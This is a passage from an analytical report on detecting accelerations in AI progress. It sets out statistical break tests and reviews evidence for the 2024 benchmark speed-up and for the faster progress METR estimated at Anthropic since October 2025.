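| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 11 | 15 |

For an index that used to rise 8 points a year, the middle row corresponds to a noise level of 2 points. The forecaster would need a year or slightly more to detect a change, but two years to know that the slope had changed and not just the level. A jump in level stays plausible for that long because the forecaster can date it partway through the new data, so that the fitted line passes through the middle of the rising scores.

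Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated benchmark scores in which AI progress suddenly doubled in speed. The method fits a line with one bend and reports an acceleration when the second slope is sufficiently steeper than the first. With moderate noise, it detected the doubling within two to three months. Increasing the noise eightfold made detection take 4.1 times as long, which agrees well with the rough rule above. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

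The method is fast, but it raises many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated progress with no acceleration, it still raised an alarm in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions. They recommend treating an alarm only as a signal to investigate further. At the average false alarm rate, an alarm would raise a forecaster's estimated probability of a doubling from 10% to only 23%, even if the method never missed a real doubling.

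### Correlated errors and record-only series

The table also assumes that the error in one measurement is unrelated to the error in the next. AI measurements often break this assumption because different models take the same tests. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the roughly 230 tasks in its suite come from about 80 families of similar tasks. If one family suits current training methods, several successive models may score too high, and the run of high scores will look like a new trend. In a long series where neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average is about three times what it would be with independent errors. An F statistic that ignores this can be too large by about the same factor.

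A change of trend takes much longer to detect when shocks are permanent. Suppose again that growth rises from 0.4 to 0.75 doublings a quarter and shocks have a standard deviation of half a doubling. If each shock affects only one measurement and there are twelve quarters of data before the break, a test for a break at a specified date has an 80% chance of detecting it after five quarters. If the shocks accumulate, as in the random walk that Farmer and Lafond used, reaching the same chance takes 17 quarters, even if the old slope is known exactly. If the old slope has to be estimated from only twelve quarters, the chance never reaches 80%, however long the new pace lasts, because the estimate remains too uncertain.

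The forecaster therefore needs to know whether the data follow a random walk or a straight trend that broke. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) lists tests for this distinction among the three major advances in the field over the previous fifteen years. But these tests have little statistical power with data from only a few dozen AI models, so a forecaster should usually calculate the forecast under both assumptions.

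A frontier series can't fall, so its errors are not normally distributed around the trend. A lucky record also raises the score the next one must beat, so their errors are correlated. Epoch AI checked its results with three alternatives to the usual list of records: the main numbered releases of three companies, the best score available on each day, and daily values on straight lines drawn between records. The last prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress. But daily values are suitable only for comparing prediction errors. Two years contain 730 days but perhaps ten records, so a forecaster who uses 730 as the sample size in an F test or BIC will find a break in almost any curve that isn't perfectly straight.

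### Breaks near the end of the series

Forecasters care most about the newest data, where break tests are weakest. Andrews's critical values for the middle 70% of a series exclude breaks in the last 15%, which is about three points in a series of 17. Hansen warns that estimates become misleading when a proposed break is too close to either end. The Chow test can be used near the ends, but it then depends heavily on the errors being normally distributed.

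Andrews developed another test for this situation, which Hansen describes. The forecaster measures how far the last m points depart from the fitted trend and does the same for every earlier stretch of m points. The p-value is the share of earlier stretches that depart at least as much. The test doesn't assume that the errors are normal, but it does need a long history. With 14 earlier points and m = 3, there are only 12 earlier stretches, so even without a change of trend, the newest stretch would be the most extreme of the 13 about 8% of the time.

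Conclusions about recent breaks also change as data arrive. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* examined whether growth in output per hour had slowed in Canada since 1990. The conclusions varied considerably from year to year, partly because statisticians revised old figures and partly because new observations changed the apparent trend after the supposed break. A forecaster can check for the same instability by rerunning a test on the data available three, six and nine months earlier. If the break appears only in the latest run, its p-value deserves little weight until more models have been released.

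## The acceleration of AI benchmarks in 2024

More than two years of new models have followed the suspected acceleration of 2024, so forecasters can now compare the rival explanations with later data. Epoch AI has analysed the suspected acceleration three times using public scores, and METR's time horizons provide a second record.

### Epoch's first analysis

Epoch AI first looked for a break in ECI scores up to December 2025. It recalculated the index to include older models, for a total of 149 models from December 2021 onwards. Seventeen of them had set a record when they came out, and Epoch fitted a line with one bend to their scores. The best fit bends on 8 April 2024, where the slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

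The bent line had a BIC 3.4 points lower than a straight line, which gives it odds of about 5.7 to 1. Epoch also drew 2,000 random resamples of the record scores, and the bent line had the lower BIC in about 80% of them. The 90% interval for the ratio between the two slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1, so the size of the speed-up is uncertain. A forecaster who initially puts the yearly chance of a lasting speed-up at 5% to 15% would put the chance of one in a four-year series at 19% to 48%. Odds of 5.7 to 1 raise this to between 56% and 84%, or somewhat less if the errors of successive records are correlated.

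The slope before the break is less certain than the slope after it. Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023, because models from that period took few of the tests. The interval for GPT-3.5's score runs from 104 to 122, and those 18 points equal more than two years of progress at the earlier slope.

One score also seems to have the wrong date. Epoch's data listed Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 points in May 2024, but a later edition of the index lists the May version at 127.2 and the September version at 132.7. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, replaces Gemini in the list of record scores, the best-fitting break moves only to mid-May.

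When Epoch used the same method on METR's time horizons, it found a smaller speed-up of 40%, in October 2024.

### Four measures and eight curves

A line with a bend can fit the data better than a straight line even if progress has been accelerating smoothly all along, and the first analysis did not test any smooth curves. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI therefore compared how well eight curves fit four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two indices it built itself.

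One of these indices covers mathematics and combines results from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, a mock version of the AIME school competition and the MathArena site. Epoch used the same kind of S-shaped curve as for the ECI, but estimated the difficulty of each question instead of each benchmark. The other index comes from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems, with a correction for guessing and for problems where a perfect score is impossible.

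| Curve | Formula for the score | How the slope behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Can change, along with the level |
| Bent line | One line, or two that meet | Changes once, if BIC favours a bend |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c × ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
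| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a pace that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

METR's horizons are already on a logarithmic scale here, so the exponential curve represents double-exponential growth in the horizons themselves. None of the eight curves levels off, so the study could distinguish steady growth from acceleration but was not designed to detect an approaching ceiling.

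Epoch prepared each dataset as the usual list of records and in the three alternative ways. It then ranked the curves on each of the four versions by their six-month error in expanding-window validation. To check whether the ranking was stable on daily series, it left out a tenth of the data at a time instead of a single observation.

The shortest fitting period ended in January 2024 for METR's horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Only the METR and ECI tests began well before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The WeirdML test began after that release, so it could show which curve matched later progress, but not which would have stayed accurate when reasoning models arrived.

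The reasoning split did best across the ECI, METR's horizons and mathematics, where reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A single straight line did best for WeirdML. These conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data. But the evidence against the old straight line is much stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement. On any one measure, several accelerating curves did almost as well as the split, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

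### Linear growth at a higher rate

By September 2026, Epoch AI had enough reasoning models to fit a separate line to them. Scores rose by 14 points a year across the 13 reasoning models that had set records since September 2024. They rose by 6 points a year across the ten non-reasoning models that set records from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch used a simple rule that counts every model up to GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, except for seven named models, and every later model as reasoning.

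The newer scores fit a straight line well, but the slope could still be rising. If it had climbed steadily from 10 to 18 points a year over those 21 months, the scores would have strayed only about 1.2 points from the best straight line, which is less than the error in a typical score. If the slope kept climbing at that rate, the index would gain about 45 points over the next two years, instead of 28 along the straight line.

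The old slope of 6 points a year depends heavily on GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023. The next record, Claude 3 Opus, scored only 126.5 almost a year later. A line through the nine non-reasoning records without GPT-4 rises by about 11 points a year. The pace more than doubled if the forecaster counts the slow year after GPT-4, but rose by only about a third if they start from Claude 3 Opus. Leaving GPT-4 out is hard to justify because it was the best model for most of that year. But the 90% interval for its score runs from 121 to 130, and a true score near the lower end would make the earlier slope steeper.

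Later scores test Epoch's line, which was fitted to records up to June 2026. The line predicts 168.0 for mid-November, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1 for a new record. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, reports scores of 173.4 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 169.8 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Both are inside the interval, although Fable 5.2 is about four and a half months ahead of the line.

At its old trend, the index would have reached only about 147 by then. Even if it had jumped to the level of the first reasoning models in September 2024 and then grown at its old rate, it would have reached only 151. So neither noise nor a one-time jump alone can plausibly explain the index's 2024 bend any longer.

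### METR's doubling times and the choice of window

METR's time horizons have also grown faster recently, but how much faster depends on the start date the forecaster chooses. The table gives METR's January 2026 estimates of the doubling time, with confidence intervals where METR published them.

| Models since | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
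| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Much of the difference comes from a flat stretch in 2023. On the newer suite, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November version has one of 3.6 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025, about 6.5 doublings from either. Those doublings averaged 151 days each counting from March 2023, but 116 counting from November. Starting the window at the end of a flat stretch shortens the estimated doubling time because it leaves out the slow months but keeps all the later growth.

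The flat stretch barely affects the longest window, because early and late points have the most influence on the slope of a fitted line. That line starts in 2019 with GPT-2, which had a horizon of about two seconds. METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 rather than retesting them on the newer suite. The revision lowered GPT-4's horizons and raised those of the newest models, yet the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. METR noted only that the points now fit a straight line slightly less well.

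If the pace changed in 2024, both the 196-day and the 131-day figures combine growth from before and after the change. The 89-day figure avoids this, but it rests on the fewest models, and METR gave no confidence interval for it. As a rough check, the ECI's growth of 14 points a year, at 5 points per doubling, corresponds to a doubling time of about 130 days, close to METR's estimate for the period since 2023. For a forecast several years ahead, 89 days is therefore better treated as the fast end of a range than as the new central estimate.

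The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a separate series for cybersecurity tasks. Its estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7, equivalent to a rise in annual growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold, and two later models exceeded both trends. The series is a useful second check because its tasks differ from METR's, but cybersecurity also depends on programming, and a computer can usually verify whether an attack worked. The falling estimate also doesn't show when growth sped up, since a fit to a longer record can steepen well after the pace has changed.

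### What changed in 2024

Epoch AI links the acceleration to several developments that arrived within a few months of each other. Models began to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Developers put more resources into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. They also put more into inference, the computation a model uses while it answers. Because these changes overlap, the curve alone cannot show how much each contributed, but comparing pairs of related models gives some idea.

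DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built its reasoning model R1 on the base model behind DeepSeek-V3. In Epoch AI's scores, V3 has 133.1 points and R1, released less than a month later, has 139.7. The 6.6-point difference equals about a year of progress at the old slope. The gain was smaller for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which scored one point more than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash from a month earlier. On METR's original tasks, R1's horizon was 27 minutes and V3's was 18, a gain of just over half a doubling.

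Teaching a model to reason can therefore explain a one-time jump in scores, but sustained faster progress requires something that keeps improving. Reinforcement learning is the leading candidate because developers could expand it quickly from a small base. Suppose total training computation grows fourfold a year, and reinforcement learning's share of it starts at 1% and grows tenfold a year. Computation for reinforcement learning then grows 40-fold a year, or 5.3 doublings annually. After two years the share would reach 100%, so growth would have to fall to fourfold a year, or two doublings. If each doubling adds the same number of points, progress from this source would slow by more than half.

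The notes to Epoch AI's data contain rough estimates of the real shares. Training beyond the base model added about a fifth to the computation used for R1. For OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, reinforcement learning used about 10% as much computation as pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. For xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, it used between 10% and 100% as much. These figures support the view that reinforcement learning started from a small base, but they suggest that at least one company may have used up most of the room for rapid expansion by mid-2025.

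Spending on inference could also steepen the curve, as long as that spending keeps rising. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more computation for each answer, and their advantage in the ECI has grown.

| Model | Standard version | Pro version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
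| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

Each difference is small compared with the error in the scores. Excluding the Pro versions lowers the slope of the reasoning records only from about 14 to 13 points a year, so this kind of extra inference explains only a small part of the acceleration. The total contribution of inference may be larger, because the comparison doesn't capture any increase in inference by the standard models.

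### The timing objection

Epoch's first analysis dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview, the first reasoning model. The 90% interval for that date ends on 19 August, still more than three weeks before the release. This timing is evidence against reasoning models having caused the acceleration.

Part of this gap arises because Epoch required the two fitted lines to meet at the break, which ruled out a sudden jump. In the September 2026 update, the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line. If both lines are extended backwards from September 2024, they meet in early February 2024. So if a jump and a steeper slope both began in September 2024, a fit that allows no jumps could place the break seven months too early. The October 2024 break in METR's horizons also fits reasoning models better than the April date does.

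However, this does not explain why non-reasoning models gained 11 points between February 2024 and February 2025, after almost no gain in the previous year. Nearly a third of that gain came before o1-preview. Some observers suspect that Anthropic had already used reinforcement learning to improve the coding of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024. Developers may also have been making up for a slow 2023. Reasoning models probably account for the jump and much of the later pace, but some of the acceleration seems to have begun without them.

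### The prediction that the faster pace would fade

In early 2026, some forecasters expected the faster pace to be temporary. They argued that once reinforcement learning took up a large share of training computation, developers would no longer be able to scale it up so quickly. They expected the horizon to return to doubling about every seven months in late 2026 or 2027. Even then, capability would stay permanently ahead of the old trend because of the gains made in the fast years.

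By November 2026, the ECI showed no sign of the predicted slowdown. When Epoch collected its data on 1 September, no model had beaten Claude Fable 5's June score of 162.5, and the trend line had passed 165. The autumn scores of 169.8 and 173.4 were above the line again, but before then a forecaster could have read the summer pause as the slowdown.

METR's record is less complete. Metavert notes that when it checked METR's horizon page on 6 October, the latest logged update was from 8 May. In November, The Information published a doubling time of about 3.6 months for METR's longer tasks. This is well below seven months, but a doubling time from a new suite cannot be compared directly with the old ones.

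The prediction has therefore not come true in 2026 on these measures, but it could still come true in 2027. A limit on reinforcement learning could still matter if another source of growth has replaced it for now. Todd warns in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one strong result on agentic tasks, which a model carries out over many steps, may reflect an unusually large increase in training computation that developers cannot sustain. Forecasters should therefore watch how fast spending on training grows, as well as whether the newest model is above the line.

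### Beyond mathematics and programming

The three measures that accelerated mostly test mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, which suits reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in work where correctness is harder to verify.

WeirdML suggests that the speed-up may not even cover all programming. Models must write working machine-learning code with only five submissions and no outside tools. Recent training has not focused on such restrictions, so its benefits may depend on the conditions a model works under as well as on the subject.

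Results for Fable 5.2 are similarly uneven. In thezvi's list, the best score for a Claude model on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work on a computer, rose from 58.7% to 74.6%. On HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, it fell from 62% to 60%, but on a version for medical professionals it rose from 63% to 67%. On a benchmark of legal work, it rose only from 6.4% to 7.2%. Anthropic also reports large gains in controlling robots, including on tasks it had not specifically trained the model for, so some improvements carry over to other fields.

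Results from one new model cannot show whether the rate of progress in medicine or law has changed. Forecasters would need several years of results on the same tests, from before and after 2024, and Epoch found few benchmarks that cover such a wide range of models. Until such results exist, forecasters can use the faster pace for mathematics and for programming with checkable results, but for other work they should use a wider range of rates that includes the old pace.

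## Faster progress since October 2025 and its possible causes

The 2024 acceleration appeared in public scores, and later models from several companies have confirmed it. The second suspected acceleration concerns only Anthropic, and much of the evidence comes from models that outsiders cannot test. Forecasters have only about a year of data on it, but this time outside researchers have been able to look for the cause inside the company. If AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, better AI could raise the pace again, whereas a single large training run or a burst of hiring would have a more limited effect.

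### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

The argument started in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in Anthropic's largest family. Anthropic had fitted a straight line to the AECI scores of eight of its models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, about five months ahead of the trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the lead slightly higher, at six months, because Anthropic made eight months of progress in two.

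Both figures compare Mythos Preview only with Anthropic's earlier models. A company that has been behind the frontier can release a model that is far above its own trend but close to the industry's. Anthropic may also tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which would raise their AECI scores more than their scores on Epoch's public index.

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, scored only 1.0 point above the old trend line. This is consistent with a one-time jump in scores that came with the larger size of the Mythos models. It is weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research, because Opus 4.7 is a smaller model and its developers had little time to benefit from Mythos Preview.

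Forecasting AI Futures quotes Anthropic as attributing the gains it could identify to "human research, not AI assistance". The people responsible for those gains told the company in interviews that the models available at the time had not helped much. Anthropic admitted that it could not support this claim publicly because the details would help competitors.

A larger training run probably contributed too. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year. If it accounts for all 13.6 points of yearly progress, a run would have to be 1.8 times as large as the trend predicts to add 5.8 points. If it accounts for only half, the run would have to be 3.3 times as large. There is no reliable public figure for Mythos Preview's training compute. One rough guess is 10²⁷ operations, which is about on the industry's long-run trend but could still be well above Anthropic's own trend.

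### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic checks for acceleration by fitting two connected lines to its index and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, the company's data cover about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

The published ratios rose during the autumn. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7, and METR's November estimate was 1.9. This rise does not establish continuous acceleration, because the September figure was only a lower bound and 1.7 is well within METR's error range. The three estimates also share most of their data.

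Anthropic's August risk report addressed a different quantity, the effect of AI on the company's own research. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making that research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

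KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the measurement error, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a dramatic acceleration of research as a reason for stronger precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

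### METR's assessment

METR published its main assessment on 5 November 2026. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews, and Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of efficiency in different stages of training, and figures on computing power, staff numbers, code and spending on AI agents. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

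Three of these models are especially important because they extend the curve beyond anything public. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. For models that were never released, METR could use the date when most Anthropic employees gained access.

METR found that AECI scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's earlier slope was 13.6 points a year, so this ratio implies a new slope of about 26 points a year. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the two years before it.

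A level jump at Mythos cannot easily produce that much progress. If Anthropic had gained 5.8 points once and otherwise kept its old slope, it would have gained 19.4 points in the year to October 2026. A slope 1.9 times as steep would have given 25.8. The difference of 6.4 points is larger than the error in a typical score, and the three newest models all help measure it. This is why, as Brinsa reports, the unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. However, the three newest models are not independent evidence, because models that a company trains within a few months of each other probably share methods and data, and one unusually successful technique could raise all their scores.

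### How uncertain the doubling is

The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the error in each model's score. Brinsa points out that it leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and the assumptions of the index. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. A ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so a forecaster who quotes only the 95% interval overstates the certainty of the estimate.

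METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. METR based this range partly on interviews and internal measures, and its team did not fully agree on it. The range applies only to well-specified tasks, where someone can state clearly what counts as success.

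The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the Anthropic-only series exaggerates the speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the other companies' scores are misleading.

Anthropic catching up with the frontier could also explain the difference. If Anthropic and the combined frontier both used to rise by 13.6 points a year, their new slopes would be about 26 for Anthropic and 19 for the frontier. Anthropic would have had to start the year 7 points behind the frontier and draw level by the end. Roughly half of Anthropic's extra progress would then be catch-up, and the other half would be faster progress at the frontier.

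METR listed further reasons why its estimate of the acceleration might be too low or too high, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces them in German. The estimate may be too low because some growth rates have risen again recently, and because the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. It may be too high because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow.

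A slow comparison period can make a later speedup look much larger. If Anthropic's normal pace was 17 points a year and it managed only 13.6 in the comparison period, a new slope of 26 is 1.5 times normal instead of 1.9. The forecast for next year would not change, because the new slope would still be 26. But the forecaster would have a smaller speedup to explain, and less reason to look for a cause as unusual as AI that speeds up its own development.

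### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the full report, which was about 100 pages long. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. METR said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts.

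ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the redactions. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that details of what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster. He also agrees with many of METR's conclusions and thinks it is hard to say exactly how much AI is contributing.

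*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* infers from the redactions that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. But METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. A forecaster should give METR's conclusions some weight as the opinion of well-informed people, but less than data that other researchers could reanalyse.

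METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it received free use of the company's models. Bot Mutiny mentions that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also mentions METR's acknowledgement that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. But METR had openly disagreed with Anthropic's risk reports in both May and November, so it is unlikely that it was simply deferring to the company.

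### What the 80% figure means

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has risen by a factor of 1.9, the remaining 20% of the increase is 0.18 of the old pace, so without AI's added contribution Anthropic would be moving 1.18 times as fast as before. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives an AI-attributable speed-up of 1.6 since October 2025. At the ends of METR's range, where the total speed-up is 1.3 or 3, the same calculation gives 1.2 or 2.1.

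This factor is relative to 2024 and 2025, when Anthropic's researchers were already using AI. It would be larger relative to research done entirely without AI. It also describes the pace in October 2026, not the gain over the whole year. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, which credits human researchers, is consistent with this.

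METR's curve bends once, in October 2025, and has a constant slope afterwards. If human advances caused much of the early speed-up and AI causes most of it now, AI's contribution must have grown about as fast as the other causes faded, or the slope would have changed again. This is possible, and the scores are too noisy to rule out a second bend. But the curve shows no sign of a shift from one cause to another, so the evidence for one comes from the interviews and the redacted measures.

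METR also reasons partly by elimination. It had expected no marked acceleration, because research gets harder as easy ideas run out and progress depends heavily on computing power. Doubling the pace should therefore require a remarkable increase in some input. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before. The remaining possible explanations are increases in staff, experiments or AI assistance, or that researchers found some unusually good ideas.

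### Catching up and reasoning training

The most developed rival explanation comes from the blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of short posts begun that year and still growing. In the public ECI, the frontier accelerated in 2024 because OpenAI's models did. Anthropic's models did not accelerate until late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once and was otherwise about constant. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's acceleration shouldn't have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving a year later.

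This explains why the industry's frontier has not sped up fourfold, because the frontier followed OpenAI's slope while OpenAI led and now follows Anthropic's. The explanation also needs no new cause. But Anthropic released a model with extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the suspected break. The explanation therefore requires that Anthropic scaled up this kind of training long after introducing it.

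METR's finding on training compute is evidence against the explanation, though not decisive. METR saw figures for reinforcement learning as well as for the total, and if Anthropic had suddenly expanded reinforcement learning, the compute used for it should have grown faster. But a company can also make reinforcement learning more effective without using more compute, and the public cannot see the relevant figures.

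Simple catching up, in which Anthropic copies what others already know, has become a less convincing explanation since the company took the lead. Claude Fable 5.2 is 3.6 points ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on the public index, and a company that was only closing a gap should slow to the leaders' pace when it draws level. This objection doesn't apply to nostalgebraist's version, because a company that was already improving faster when it adopted a better training method can overtake the others and stay ahead.

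OpenAI, which relies heavily on AI agents in its own research, offers another test of the rival explanations. If AI assistance now doubles the pace of progress, OpenAI's progress should be speeding up too. Its internal index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is not obviously a second acceleration. This is only weak evidence, however, because there is no earlier slope on the same index for comparison.

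### Spending and hiring

Steadily rising spending can sustain a trend but can't explain why it steepened. To explain that, spending must have grown faster than before or gone to something that responds more strongly to it. Todd's revenue figures show how easily forecasters can mistake steady growth at individual companies for a general acceleration. The combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up mainly because Anthropic's share of it rose.

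Anthropic's revenue had therefore been growing very quickly for years, and its ability to pay for research did not suddenly start to grow in October 2025. Spending could still have caused the bend if Anthropic changed what it spent the money on. Brinsa reports that one researcher METR interviewed called hiring probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI assistance they now try many more ideas.

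Hiring alone would have to be very large to double the pace of progress, because extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work and compete for the same computers. If we assume, purely for illustration, that the pace rises with the square root of research effort, doubling it takes four times the effort, and twice the effort raises it by a factor of about 1.4. Hiring could therefore account for a good part of the speed-up, especially if the pace actually rose by a factor of only 1.3 or 1.4. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

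### Training aimed at benchmarks

Benchmark scores can also rise faster because developers train on problems that resemble the tests. Anthropic's index consists mainly of internal benchmarks, so the people who train its models can see the results that define the curve. METR's second explanation for the ratio of 1.4 suggests that Anthropic trains on such problems less than its competitors do. But that is only one of two explanations, and even if it is correct, Anthropic could still be doing so more than it did a year earlier.

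Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, meaning that models now get nearly every answer right. On an S-shaped curve, a rise from 95% to 97.5% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 67%. For a benchmark whose steepness *a* is 0.1, either rise equals about 7 points, or half a year of Anthropic's earlier progress. On a 200-question test, going from 95% to 97.5% takes five more correct answers, so a few faulty questions or lucky guesses can shift the estimate considerably. Faulty questions may also prevent any model from reaching a high score, which would hide progress.

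METR's November update on public models, by Kinniment and colleagues, is a useful check because METR ran the tests itself, but it cannot show how Anthropic's unreleased models would perform.

### Productivity surveys and code counts

Anthropic's staff think AI is speeding up their research. In informal Slack polls in October, they estimated that the company's best internal model made them 12 times as productive, about double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae.

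People often misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a 2025 experiment in which METR recruited 16 experienced software developers and randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 of their tasks. The developers thought AI had made them 20% more productive, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the result isn't evidence about the speed-up in late 2026, but it shows that even the direction of a self-reported effect can be wrong.

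In a later METR survey, 349 technical workers reported a median increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, according to METR's *Featured Research*. METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately because someone may finish twice as many tasks while the additional ones matter less. It considers such surveys a cheap complement to other evidence, but warns that people have trouble answering complicated quantitative questions. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the wording could have influenced the results.

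Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, it would not mean that the company progresses 12 times as fast. If AI makes someone 12 times faster at half of their work, the whole job still takes 54% as long as before, so they are 1.8 times as fast overall. Experiments also have to wait for computers, and some of the additional experiments lead nowhere.

Counting code avoids the problem of self-reporting but has other problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled an individual researcher's output. In one common economic model, output rises by a factor of 8^s, where s is the share of a researcher's time spent coding, so output doubles if that share is one third.

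The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. If half of the new code is padding, the real increase is fourfold, and the same one-third share gives 1.6. Other METR researchers disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside source from before the Mythos announcement, also gave a lower estimate, with a speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic of about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026.

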